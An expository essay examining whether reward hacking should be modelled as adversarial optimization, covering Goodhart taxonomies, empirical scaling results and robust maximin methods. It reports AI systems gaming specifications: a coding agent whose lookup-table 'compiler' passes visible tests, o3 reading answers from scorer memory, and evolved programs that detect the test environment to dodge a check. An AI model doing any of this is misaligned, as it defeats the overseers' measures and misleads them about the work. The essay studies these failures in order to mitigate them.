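# Should specification gaming be modelled as an adversary optimizing against the designer?

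## What specification gaming is, and what calling it adversarial can mean

Specification gaming is behaviour by an AI system that scores well on the objective its designers gave it without doing what they wanted. Many researchers call it "reward hacking". Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compared it to a student who gets the right answers by copying a classmate's homework but learns nothing. They had collected about 60 cases by then. The specification is whatever produces the score, which may be a reward function written in code, a suite of software tests, a learned grader or a set of written instructions.

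Researchers disagree about how to model specification gaming. Some treat the system, or the process that trains it, as an opponent that will find every flaw, and they borrow defences from security and game theory. Others treat specification gaming as a fairly ordinary kind of error that better data or gentler optimization should reduce. The disagreement is partly about wording, because calling something an "adversary" can mean several different things.

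### Training on a score

Most well-known cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The system's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A grader scores the result of each action, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The grader can be a few lines of code, a person watching video clips, or a reward model, which is a grader that has learned from human or AI judgments.

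In symbols, a policy π has the value

J(π, R) = E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

which is the total reward R it can expect to collect, with γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounting rewards that come later. Training raises J for the reward the grader actually computes, the proxy reward. The designer cares about J for a different function, the true reward, which usually nobody has written down and often nobody could measure in full.

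Designers sometimes train on a proxy instead of the true reward because success is too rare to learn from. Winning the dungeon game NetHack means carrying an amulet up from the bottom of the dungeon, and agents do this so seldom that a reward for winning alone would teach them nothing. Researchers therefore train on the game's running score. Dharna and colleagues recount that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels killing monsters. Other goals, such as a suitably polite tone, are hard to state precisely. Commercial models also learn from proxies. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists user ratings as a stand-in for helpful conversation and passing tests as a stand-in for working code.

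A proxy can leave things out and still be safe to optimize. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) describe a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom but ignores the kitchen, a plan that scores higher on the proxy is never worse for the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true value 2), even though it is worth less to the owner. More generally, they call a proxy hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that π′ has the higher proxy value and π the higher true value. They also prove that unhackable proxies are rare.

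That definition describes what could go wrong, but deciding whether a particular policy has gone wrong requires a threshold. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) bases the threshold on a reference policy, which is a trusted starting point such as typical human driving. By this standard, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

### A boat and a compiler

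In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players understand that the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for completing the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that the company's researchers trained on these points, assuming that the score would reflect racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its loop to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

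The second case involves a far more capable system. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with two sets of tests. The agents could see the tests that checked features one at a time, but not the tests that combined those features as a real user would. When asked to write a C compiler, OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program it received and emitted code that printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

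Codex produced the lookup table inside a search procedure called AIDE, which compared candidate programs by their visible test scores. AIDE selected it over a genuine 7,900-line compiler that the agent had written earlier in the same run, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones.

Most of the failures in *SpecBench* look different. On a database task, agents often wrote separate code for each type of query. One such program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests, because the pieces could not share information. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate, and they found deliberate exploits to be rare overall. Yet their measure of reward hacking, the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate, counts both kinds of failure, giving 97 points for the lookup table and 65 for the database program. *The Verification Horizon* (Wang et al.,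 2026), a paper from the developers of the Qwen models, distinguishes two cases that a score gap alone can't separate. A wrong program can pass passively, because the tests cover too little, or because the agent actively sought out leaked information such as the published solution. The paper uses "reward hacking" only for active exploitation.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

The general phenomenon is older than machine learning. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind it in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The four examples below, all about height and basketball, come from Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy*, an earlier post that the paper builds on.

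| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy also selects for the noise in it | Height helps, but a random seven-footer is probably a worse player than the best one, who is 6′3″ |
| Extremal | Extreme proxy values lie where the usual relationship no longer holds | The tallest man on record, at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | Someone raises the proxy by a route that leaves the goal untouched | A person who wants to be taller takes up basketball, having noticed that good players are tall |
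| Adversarial | A second agent with different goals exploits the proxy | Aspiring professionals lie about their height |

The boat fits the extremal row reasonably well. Among ordinary ways of playing, more points probably did go with better racing, and the lagoon lay outside that range. It is less clear whether the boat also belongs in the adversarial row. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an agent that has goals of its own and acts knowing which metric the other party will use. The boat agent had no goal apart from the points and did not know that anyone had chosen them. The paper also covers incentive schemes under the name "cobra effect", after a story in which a bounty on dead snakes led people to breed them. In that case, the agent's goal after the bounty is its old goal plus the metric. A policy trained from scratch has no old goal to add to. A language model is harder to classify because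 it has absorbed a great deal of human writing before anyone rewards it for anything.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) put the boundary elsewhere. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the adversarial kind begins when a policy actively manipulates the proxy. They judged their own models too weak to do this and warned that their measurements might not extrapolate to models that could. Their test depends on a system's ability, while Manheim and Garrabrant's depends on whether it has separate goals, so a system could meet one test without meeting the other. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* attributes part of the difficulty to the taxonomy itself, which defines the adversarial kind by agents and the regressional and extremal kinds by statistics (the critic later partly accepted this). The complaint has some merit. As Manheim and Garrabrant note, an adversary does its damage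 through the other mechanisms, so the label identifies who caused a failure but not how it happened.

### Four claims in one word

So it remains open whether a trained policy is an adversary in the taxonomy's sense. People who use the word about AI systems may in any case mean something else by it. At least four claims are in circulation:

- Optimization selects for the specification's errors.
- The system intends to defeat the designer.
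- The system adapts to defences.
- The designer should plan for the worst case, whatever the system is like.

Selection for errors does not require an opponent. A coach who signs the tallest player on a fixed list gets someone less talented than their height suggests, though nobody on the list did anything to cause the error. AIDE chose the lookup table in the same way, by comparing pass rates and keeping the code with the higher one, whatever that code did. Selection for errors also does not automatically call for worst-case planning. Garrabrant points out that where regressional error is the only problem, the option with the highest proxy score is still the best bet, though it will tend to be worse than its score suggests.

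To say that a system intends to defeat its designer is a much stronger claim, and evidence that it knows what it is doing is not enough to support it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by an organisation that tests AI models, notes that the boat agent could not have known it was gaming, since it had no idea what people meant the game to be about. OpenAI's model o3, however, showed signs of knowing. Given the task of writing a fast program, it wrote one that took the correct answer from the scoring system's memory. METR then asked it ten times whether the plan respected the user's intention, and o3 answered no every time, though on some other tasks it reliably answered yes. But it also described its tricks openly, in code comments and in its reasoning. A system out to defeat its designer would have had good reason to hide them, so o3's conduct is better evidence of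 awareness than of hostility. What such models are pursuing is a separate and contested question.

Intent can also exist without selection or adaptation. METR's tests give the model no reward, so the model is not being optimized towards the score while they run. A model might enter such a test with a hostile aim, find no flaw to exploit, and keep repeating one trick that fails. If the model were weak enough, its designer could also reasonably skip worst-case planning.

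Evolving programs can get around a designer's defences without intent or any conception of what they are doing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes how the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He paused the system at every mutation, timed the mutant in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds levelled off but then began to climb again, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test environment's inputs. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. The programs evolved to perform their speed-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some of them passed the test and reproduced faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds down each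 line of descent.

In that story, variation and selection produced the adaptation over generations. A single agent can also adapt after training, by trying a second command when the first one fails, even in an environment with no flaw for selection to magnify.

The advice to plan for the worst concerns the designer's decision, and a designer can follow it while rejecting every claim about the system. Engineers build sea walls for the worst storm of the century without treating the sea as an adversary. Skalse and colleagues take this approach when they call a proxy hackable if some improvement on it could lower the true reward. They assume nothing about the path training takes because, they say, researchers understand the optimization of deep networks poorly. They also concede that the definition is conservative, and that a hackable proxy may be safe under limited optimization. The conservatism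 that matters for this debate is the true reward a designer gives up in ordinary cases to protect against the worst one.

The rival positions differ over which of these claims they accept. Worst-case optimization requires only the advice about planning. Adversarial training, which searches for exploits and fixes them in rounds, makes most sense if new exploits appear as old ones are fixed. Game-theoretic models come closest to assuming intent because they give the system its own goals, although the mathematics requires only that those goals differ from the designer's. Many people who would never call a model an opponent agree that optimization selects for errors.

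### Benign error

Those people have in mind benign error, a gap between proxy and true reward that nothing is trying to exploit. The error is benign only in that sense, and the damage may still be large.

In its statistical form, specification gaming occurs because every score contains some error and hard selection magnifies it. Manheim, in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, calls regressional and extremal failures mistakes of over-optimization and thinks they should be avoidable, by limiting how hard a system optimizes or by letting people correct the metric as it goes. He grants that some divergence is inevitable when a system optimizes a fixed, imperfect metric without limit, but he thinks designers can prevent the harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats regressional failure more lightly and recommends Bayes' rule, which here means discounting a high score by the amount of luck it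 probably contains. That works if the designer knows roughly how the errors are distributed. It helps less in the extremal case, where the relationship between the score and the goal changes somewhere beyond the data.

The other form of benign error is a habit learned in training. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) placed coding models in an environment from which the answers had been carefully removed, and nearly all of them searched for the answers anyway. Gui argues that this is a "learned shortcut", which the models picked up in training environments that did leak answers, and "not a sign of intelligence". If that is right, the models search because searching was rewarded in training, and the training environments are what need fixing. But Gui observed finished models and trained none, so the leaky environments are inferred from the models' behaviour.

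## The case for treating the optimizer as an adversary

Even if Gui is right about the learned shortcut, some earlier training run must have found it. The case for an adversary model rests on that kind of search. Proponents argue that a strong search for high scores will turn up flaws about as reliably as an enemy would, even if no model wishes its designer harm, and that designers should prepare accordingly.

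*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a learning system as having an "adversarial relationship with its reward function", because it will exploit any mistake in the reward, whatever the designer meant. For example, an agent could get an enormous score by exploiting a buffer overflow in its reward code, a programming error that lets data spill into memory where it doesn't belong. From the agent's point of view, this is simply how the environment works. The agent's opponent here is the reward function, not the designer, and it is a weak opponent because it cannot respond. The paper therefore suggests making the reward function an agent too, one that looks for situations the system rates highly and a person would rate low. It adds that this checker would have to be more powerful than the system it checks.

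"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) classed reward hacking as a kind of accident. It expected reward hacking to become more common because complicated programs have more bugs and complicated agents have more ways to reach them. But it conceded that developers of the relatively simple systems of the time could often correct such problems without much harm. For example, an advertising system with an obviously broken feedback loop loses some revenue until someone replaces it.

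### Helper models as targets

Many designers now use a learned model as the grader. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, written for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Gleave and McLean (2023) call such a model a "helper" and the system it trains or checks the "main system". They argue that helpers will have weaknesses that main systems will often exploit.

Their most striking evidence of weakness comes from Go. FAR.AI researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97% of its games. The researchers chose Go because they expected a program built to withstand an opponent to be unusually hard to exploit.

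Whether a main system exploits its helper depends on incentive and ability. The incentive is high when the helper supplies the training signal, as a reward model does in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and low when the main system only imitates examples. In imitation, the closest equivalent to reward hacking is fitting the examples too closely, which Gleave and McLean consider relatively benign. A tool that only inspects finished models creates no direct incentive, but it creates some indirect incentive if developers use its results to abort or adjust training runs. Ability depends on computing power and on what the main system can find out about the helper. It may have a general idea of how such tests work, be able to query the helper, or have the helper's full code and weights. Gleave and McLean rate the risk as high for training on a reward model and low to medium for imitation,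 and describe these ratings as subjective.

This is more useful than a blanket claim that optimizers are adversaries, because it predicts where gaming should appear. The Go result is weaker support than it looks, because it shows that a dedicated attack can beat a very strong system, but an ordinary training run may search much less effectively. Gleave and McLean acknowledge that the "adversary" may in practice be "a relatively stupid optimization process" such as stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights.

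In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thinks people conflate several reasons for assuming the worst. One is that something is optimizing against you. If a misaligned AI proposes plans and ten smart people check them for tricks, it will probably find a plan with a trick they miss, even if such plans are rare among all possible plans. Another reason is that most of the available options happen to be bad, though nothing is selecting for the bad ones. The risk then depends on how common the bad options are, so if half the policies that SGD might find were safe, the designer would have even odds of getting a safe one.

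Other reasons on his list concern where to spend effort. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, because a scheme that is secure under this assumption also works in easier cases. A researcher who thinks disaster is unlikely may still do the most good by preparing for scenarios worse than the expected one. And a hundred individually improbable failures may be worth preventing one by one.

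Training on a score does not exactly fit either of Shlegeris's first two situations. SGD favours policies that score well, which differs from both seeking out harmful policies and sampling policies at random. A rare exploit is therefore more dangerous than its rarity suggests if scores rise steadily on the way to it, and much less dangerous if training could reach it only by chance.

### The argument in four steps

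Put as premises, the case runs as follows:

1. Practical specifications contain flaws.
2. Training finds policies with high scores.
3. The highest scores lie disproportionately on the flaws.
4. Stronger search finds more of them.

If all four hold, a designer should expect a strong enough optimizer to find the flaws, much as an opponent would.

The best-supported premise is that flaws exist, and a theorem by Skalse and colleagues supports it. A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward. They prove that when the designer allows every policy, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is trivial, giving every policy the same value. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum.

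The proof is short if a policy may toss a coin at the start and then follow one of two plans. Suppose the proxy and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders, and neither reward gives every policy the same value. Some policy is then best under both rewards, and another is worst under both. Let π_λ be the mixture that follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. Its value rises steadily with λ under either reward. Any policy π therefore has the same true value as some mixture π_α and the same proxy value as some mixture π_β. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between them would have a higher value than π under one reward and a lower value under the other, which contradicts the assumption. So α = β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies identically.

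Even the proxy that looked safe for the cleaning robot, with 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. If the robot switches from always cleaning the kitchen, and the bedroom nine times in ten, to cleaning only the attic, its score rises from 0.9 to 1 while the value to the owner falls from 1.9 to 1. But a robot that fully maximizes this proxy cleans the attic and the bedroom every time, which is worth at least 2 out of a possible 3. So the theorem shows that flaws exist, but not that optimization has terrible results. A proxy counts as hackable even if its only flaw is that it gives a low score to some wonderful policy, as when a robot learning to wash dishes misses a way to solve climate change. Skalse and colleagues also prove that if the designer allows only a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always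 exist.

The premise that training finds high scores is nearly true by design, although reinforcement learning often settles on mediocre policies. Zhao and colleagues found that the coding agents they tested could all pass nearly every visible test.

The claim that the highest scores lie on flaws is the weakest step. If an honest program can pass every test, a dishonest one cannot score higher, so the search should favour it only if it is easier to find. The results in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) are consistent with this. Thaman gave 13 models multi-step tasks that they could solve honestly but that also offered shortcuts, such as a stray file containing the answers. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder variants, and Thaman suggests that their training suppresses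 exploits only while an honest solution remains manageable. Scores without a ceiling are more dangerous because an exploit can then outscore honest work, as the boat did by circling its lagoon.

### Do stronger optimizers game more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of the claim about stronger search. They built nine flawed proxies across four simulated environments (road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid). They trained agents on each proxy, varied network size by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, and measured the true reward. As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them.

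In one traffic case, the designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars they control merge onto the highway. Larger ones stop those cars on the ramp, because merging would slow the many vehicles already on the road. Average speed rises, but the passengers on the ramp stay stuck. Pan and colleagues also found that proxy and true reward correlated positively in most of their environments, so this correlation did not prevent hacking. They concluded that extrapolating from weaker agents would miss some failures. But four of the nine proxies produced no drop in true reward. In Riverraid, agents rewarded for surviving while shooting little flew better as they grew, so they also earned more true reward.

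Work from 2026 on language models complicates the pattern. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, had smaller gaps between visible and held-out results. The gap was larger on longer tasks, growing at the 90th percentile by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Longer searches did not remove the gap, and the most severe cases often got worse. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise found less hacking in larger models, but the lowest rate for any combination of size, data and reward was 11.9%, in a model with 32 billion parameters and an improved reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) scaled agents up to 14 billion parameters in simple test worlds, and the same basic failure remained. *Proxy Reward Internalization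 and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a size threshold in a single environment, where visible hacking appeared only in models that could also predict, to a measurable degree, what the evaluator would accept.

These results are easier to reconcile if "stronger" has two meanings. A larger network in Pan and colleagues' experiments was better at raising the proxy and had no other source of information about what the designer wanted. A more capable language model is also better at working out what the user wants and at doing the job properly. Training on scores may predict gaming better than general ability does. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models that share a base model. The one trained mainly on examples exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of cases, and the one trained by reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. Other parts of their later training also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

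### Indifference and scarce resources

The obvious objection is that an enemy would try to minimize the true reward, whereas a gaming system only maximizes the proxy. The boat was not trained to lose the race. An indifferent optimizer might leave much of what the designer values alone, in which case designers who plan for an enemy would be preparing for the wrong problem.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show when indifference is enough to cause harm. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but a robot's score depends on only some of them. The attributes draw on shared resources, so past a certain point one can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a minimum value. Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot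 could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that is scored, so the optimization would not have converged.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total value of 20. Suppose the score covers only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero. The system then ends with about 7.1 of each, for a total of about 14.1. Diversity and well-being fall to zero, although reducing them was not part of the system's objective. But the designer still gets about 70% of the best possible value, so driving omitted features to their minimum is not necessarily a disaster.

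Their second theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing any fixed proxy that leaves something out eventually pushes total value below any given level. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Formally, for every value u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set, meaning a closed and bounded one. This tends to hold when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before, or requires giving up more of everything else. The second condition is that the floors on the attributes are low enough.

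The result depends on a score that always rewards more and on optimization that never stops. A limited version applies to the boat, since it can't race while it circles the lagoon. The result applies less well to a test suite, where an agent with full marks gains nothing by taking more from elsewhere.

The same model also shows why the difference between indifference and malice still matters, because a designer who took the robot for a true enemy would miss a useful option. If the robot may destroy any amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in score, the designer's best guarantee comes from switching it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this unsatisfying and go on to assume an "efficient" robot, which gives up omitted attributes only when doing so helps its score. The designer can then make steady gains by scoring whatever matters most at the moment and revising the score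 before the world has changed much.

### When gaming would be catastrophic

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) observe that most recorded reward hacking is benign and that designers can typically fix the objective, and they ask what would change that. In their example, a coding agent runs the software for a power grid and is scored on how few outages occur and whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A simple or random program could hardly do such damage, because it would lack the skill even to get its changes accepted.

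Marklund and colleagues compare a robot that acts at random with a superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen reward. The first falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe. The second rearranges the world to suit its reward, and almost any such arrangement is terrible for people. They note that an agent that set out to minimize the true reward would typically do far worse still, but an arbitrary goal pursued with enough skill would also cause a catastrophe in their sense.

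A designer avoids this only by conveying enough information about the true reward. Their main theorem puts the minimum at

I ≥ D / p,

where I is the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true reward. D grows with the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, and p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome it aimed for. In a complicated world p is tiny, so the designer has to describe a vast number of safe alternatives in case the first ones prove unreachable. For a coding agent, they suggest, that could mean millions or billions of outcomes at terabytes each.

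Much of this enormous figure comes from assuming that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences are far more regular than that, and learned reward models depend on this regularity. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by grouping similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement remains prohibitive. But their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all reachable or all unreachable, which is also a strong assumption.

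Marklund and colleagues also prove that a crude proxy can still be useful. Under mild conditions, even a little information about the true reward can yield a proxy that beats the random baseline, provided the designer limits how hard the agent optimizes it. The danger also depends on the agent continuing to maximize a fixed objective after it learns how its environment works. Developers often stop training early and deploy the system with its weights frozen, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a system would behave as if it were still maximizing.

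## Optimizing for the worst true reward that fits the evidence

A designer who cannot write down the true reward can often still say what it might be. Robust optimization works from that list of candidates in three steps. The designer defines an uncertainty set U, which contains every true reward that fits the evidence. For each policy, an imagined opponent picks the reward in U under which that policy does worst. The designer then chooses the policy that does best against the opponent's pick:

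max over π of [ min over R in U of J(π, R) ].

This rule is usually called maximin. Suppose the designer of the boat-racing agent doesn't know whether players care about points or about finishing. Circling the lagoon is worth 12 if they care about points and 0 if they care about finishing, while racing is worth 10 either way. The worst cases are 0 for circling and 10 for racing, so the designer chooses racing. The opponent exists only in the calculation, where it only picks a reward.

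The result of maximin depends heavily on U, the set of candidate true rewards. If U contains only the proxy, maximin is the same as ordinary training on the proxy, and if it contains every conceivable reward, all policies have equally bad worst cases. The method is useful only when the designer has evidence that rules some rewards out.

Umar Syed and Robert Schapire published an early version in 2007 for systems that learn from an expert's demonstrations. Their algorithm assumes that the true reward is a weighted average of known features, which in a driving game might be speed, collisions and time spent off the road. The weights are unknown, so the algorithm looks for the policy with the largest advantage over the expert under whichever weights make that advantage smallest. Copying the expert guarantees an advantage of zero, so apart from estimation error, the chosen policy is never worse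 than the expert. It can be better if some other way of driving improves on every feature.

### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

Often the main evidence is that the proxy has tracked the goal during ordinary behaviour. In the traffic simulation, higher average speed went with shorter commutes as long as the cars drove the way people do. *Correlated Proxies* calls a proxy r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Elsewhere the two rewards may differ by any amount.

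Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, define their uncertainty set this way. They rescale the proxy to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The set contains every reward whose correlation with the proxy under that policy is r. They also fix the mean and standard deviation of these rewards, which changes the units but not the ranking of policies.

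The opponent's best move has a formula. Let L(s, a) be the number of times more often the new policy reaches situation s and takes action a than the reference policy does. Let P(s, a) be the rescaled proxy, and let g be its average under the new policy, so that g is the proxy gain over the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures the departure from the reference policy. It is the average of (L − 1)² over the reference policy's behaviour, and it equals zero if the two policies behave identically. With the true reward in the same units as the proxy, the worst reward in the set is

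R*(s, a) = r·P − √(1 − r²) · (L − 1 − g·P) / √(χ² − g²).

The correlation fixes the first term, so the opponent controls only the second. It makes the reward low wherever the new policy goes more often than the proxy value of those places would account for. Averaging R* over the new policy's behaviour gives the guarantee:

true gain over the reference policy ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

If r = 0.6, then √(1 − r²) = 0.8, and a policy with a proxy gain of 2 and χ² = 5 has a guaranteed gain of 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × √(5 − 4) = +0.4 standard deviations of true reward. For a policy with a proxy gain of 3 and χ² = 25, the same formula gives 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × √(25 − 9) = −1.4. This second policy might still be excellent, but some reward that fits the evidence would make it worse than the reference policy.

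The formula gives a positive guarantee when χ² is below g² / (1 − r²). With r = 0.6, a policy with a proxy gain of 2 keeps a positive guarantee until its χ² from the reference policy reaches 6.25. For a policy with a gain of 3, the limit is about 14.

### How this differs from an ordinary penalty

*Correlated Proxies* had already proposed an objective with nearly the same ingredients, called occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). In the units above, ORPO maximizes

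g − √(1 − r²) · √χ².

This expression has the form of a plain penalty for straying, and it comes from a theorem about the true reward. Dividing it by r gives a lower bound on the true gain. For the two policies in the example, that bound is +0.35 and −1.67, compared with +0.4 and −1.4 for Liu and colleagues' bound, which is higher because it is the exact worst case over the set. Both bounds become positive at the same value of χ², so the same policies are guaranteed improvements under both, although their ranking may differ.

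Both methods penalize differences in occupancy, meaning how often a policy ends up in each situation and takes each action there. The usual penalty in training language models compares only the probabilities of actions. In a simulation of a diabetes patient, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference policy action by action, while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The reference policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and training on the proxy without any penalty lowered it to −599. The best action-based penalties gave about −73 and −75, which prevented the collapse but did not improve on the reference policy. ORPO reached −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward. However, the researchers chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a real designer could not do.

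### Five tests

Liu and colleagues trained policies with their method, Max-Min, in five environments where earlier work had found reward hacking:

- In traffic, speed again stands in for short commutes.
- In a pandemic simulation, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns.
- In glucose control, the proxy counts the patient's expected costs and the true reward counts health risk.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes and the proxy pays a bonus for standing at a sprinkler.
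- In language-model training, a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.

They suspected that the original ORPO code estimated occupancy badly. Both methods estimate L with a network that learns to distinguish the two policies' behaviour, and in the original code this network had barely trained. They therefore also ran ORPO*, a version with a properly trained network. In the table below, the reference policy scores 0 throughout, and the worst cases exclude any behaviour the reference policy never shows.

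| Environment | r | True reward, ORPO | True reward, Max-Min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, ORPO* | Worst case, Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | 16.91 | 12.70 | −19,600 | −13,500 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −1.04 | 1.25 | −5.31 million | −4.46 million | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −8.8 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 6.28 | 4.56 | −1.51 | −1.09 | −1.37 |
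| Language model | 0.4 | 8.30 | 5.38 | −1.84 | not run | −0.10 |

Max-Min had a better worst-case reward than ORPO in every environment, sometimes by orders of magnitude, though ORPO* did better still in the tomato environment. ORPO had the higher true reward in three environments and Max-Min in two. These results show that optimizing for the worst case can lower the true reward, but not how much it typically does.

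The last column also shows that every Max-Min policy has a negative worst case, while the reference policy's worst case is exactly 0. By the maximin rule, the designer should therefore have kept the reference policy in all five environments, so training evidently didn't find the maximin policy. The Max-Min policies did earn more true reward than the reference policy in every environment, but the guarantee did not imply this.

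Nobody knows the correct r in advance. Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one whose policy had the best worst case. This does not require access to the true reward, which is an advantage over how the ORPO researchers tuned their penalty. The choice of r mattered a great deal. In the four environments where the paper gives results for all nine values, Max-Min earned less true reward than the reference policy at 23 of the 36 settings, which is reward hacking by the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. In traffic, only r = 0.3 and r = 0.4 improved on the reference policy. ORPO fell short at 21 of the 36 corresponding settings, although those covered only a narrow range of penalty strengths.

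Assuming a low correlation was also unsafe. At r = 0.1, which gives the opponent the most freedom, Max-Min did worse than the reference policy in all four environments. A true maximin policy would do at least as well as the reference policy if the true reward was in the set, so either the set left out the true reward or training did not find the maximin policy. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value of r, or estimating it from a sample of behaviour for which someone can supply the true reward. They also mention minimizing the worst regret over possible values of r.

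### Where the reference policy never goes

The guarantee holds only if the reference policy has some chance of doing everything the new policy does. The correlation is measured only on the reference policy's behaviour, so the opponent can make the true reward for any other behaviour arbitrarily low. If a policy takes even one action that the reference policy never would, its worst-case reward has no lower bound, whether that action is an exploit or a better way of doing the job.

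This is why the table leaves such behaviour out. It was rare. In traffic, it made up about 0.04% of the ORPO policy's behaviour, and the researchers detected none in Max-Min's. In the tomato world, which is small enough to count it directly, it made up 0.003% for ORPO* and 0.001% for Max-Min. Max-Min comes out ahead of ORPO* only if the designer thinks the unfamiliar situations could be worse than about −13,500, on a scale where one standard deviation of ordinary reward is 1.

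In larger environments the designer has to rely on the network that estimates L. The network flagged no unfamiliar behaviour in the pandemic and glucose simulations, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have missed rare events. So how much of the policy's behaviour the guarantee covers depends on a learned model that has errors of its own.

### Limiting the opponent to known features

An opponent that can choose any correlated reward may choose one that no designer would have meant. Liu and colleagues' second method, Linear Max-Min, assumes, as Syed and Schapire did, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. They tested it only in the traffic and pandemic environments, because the others had either a single feature or no natural list of features.

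Against this weaker opponent, Linear Max-Min had worst cases of +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic, the only ones in the study's main comparison that beat the reference policy. Its true reward was also higher than Max-Min's in both environments, at 16.46 in traffic and 3.65 in the pandemic. But when the researchers replaced the proxy's features with those of the true reward, some of which the method had not seen in training, its worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. Max-Min's stayed at about −0.06 and −1.11. A narrower set of possible rewards allows a more useful guarantee, but that guarantee can fail if the designer leaves out a relevant feature.

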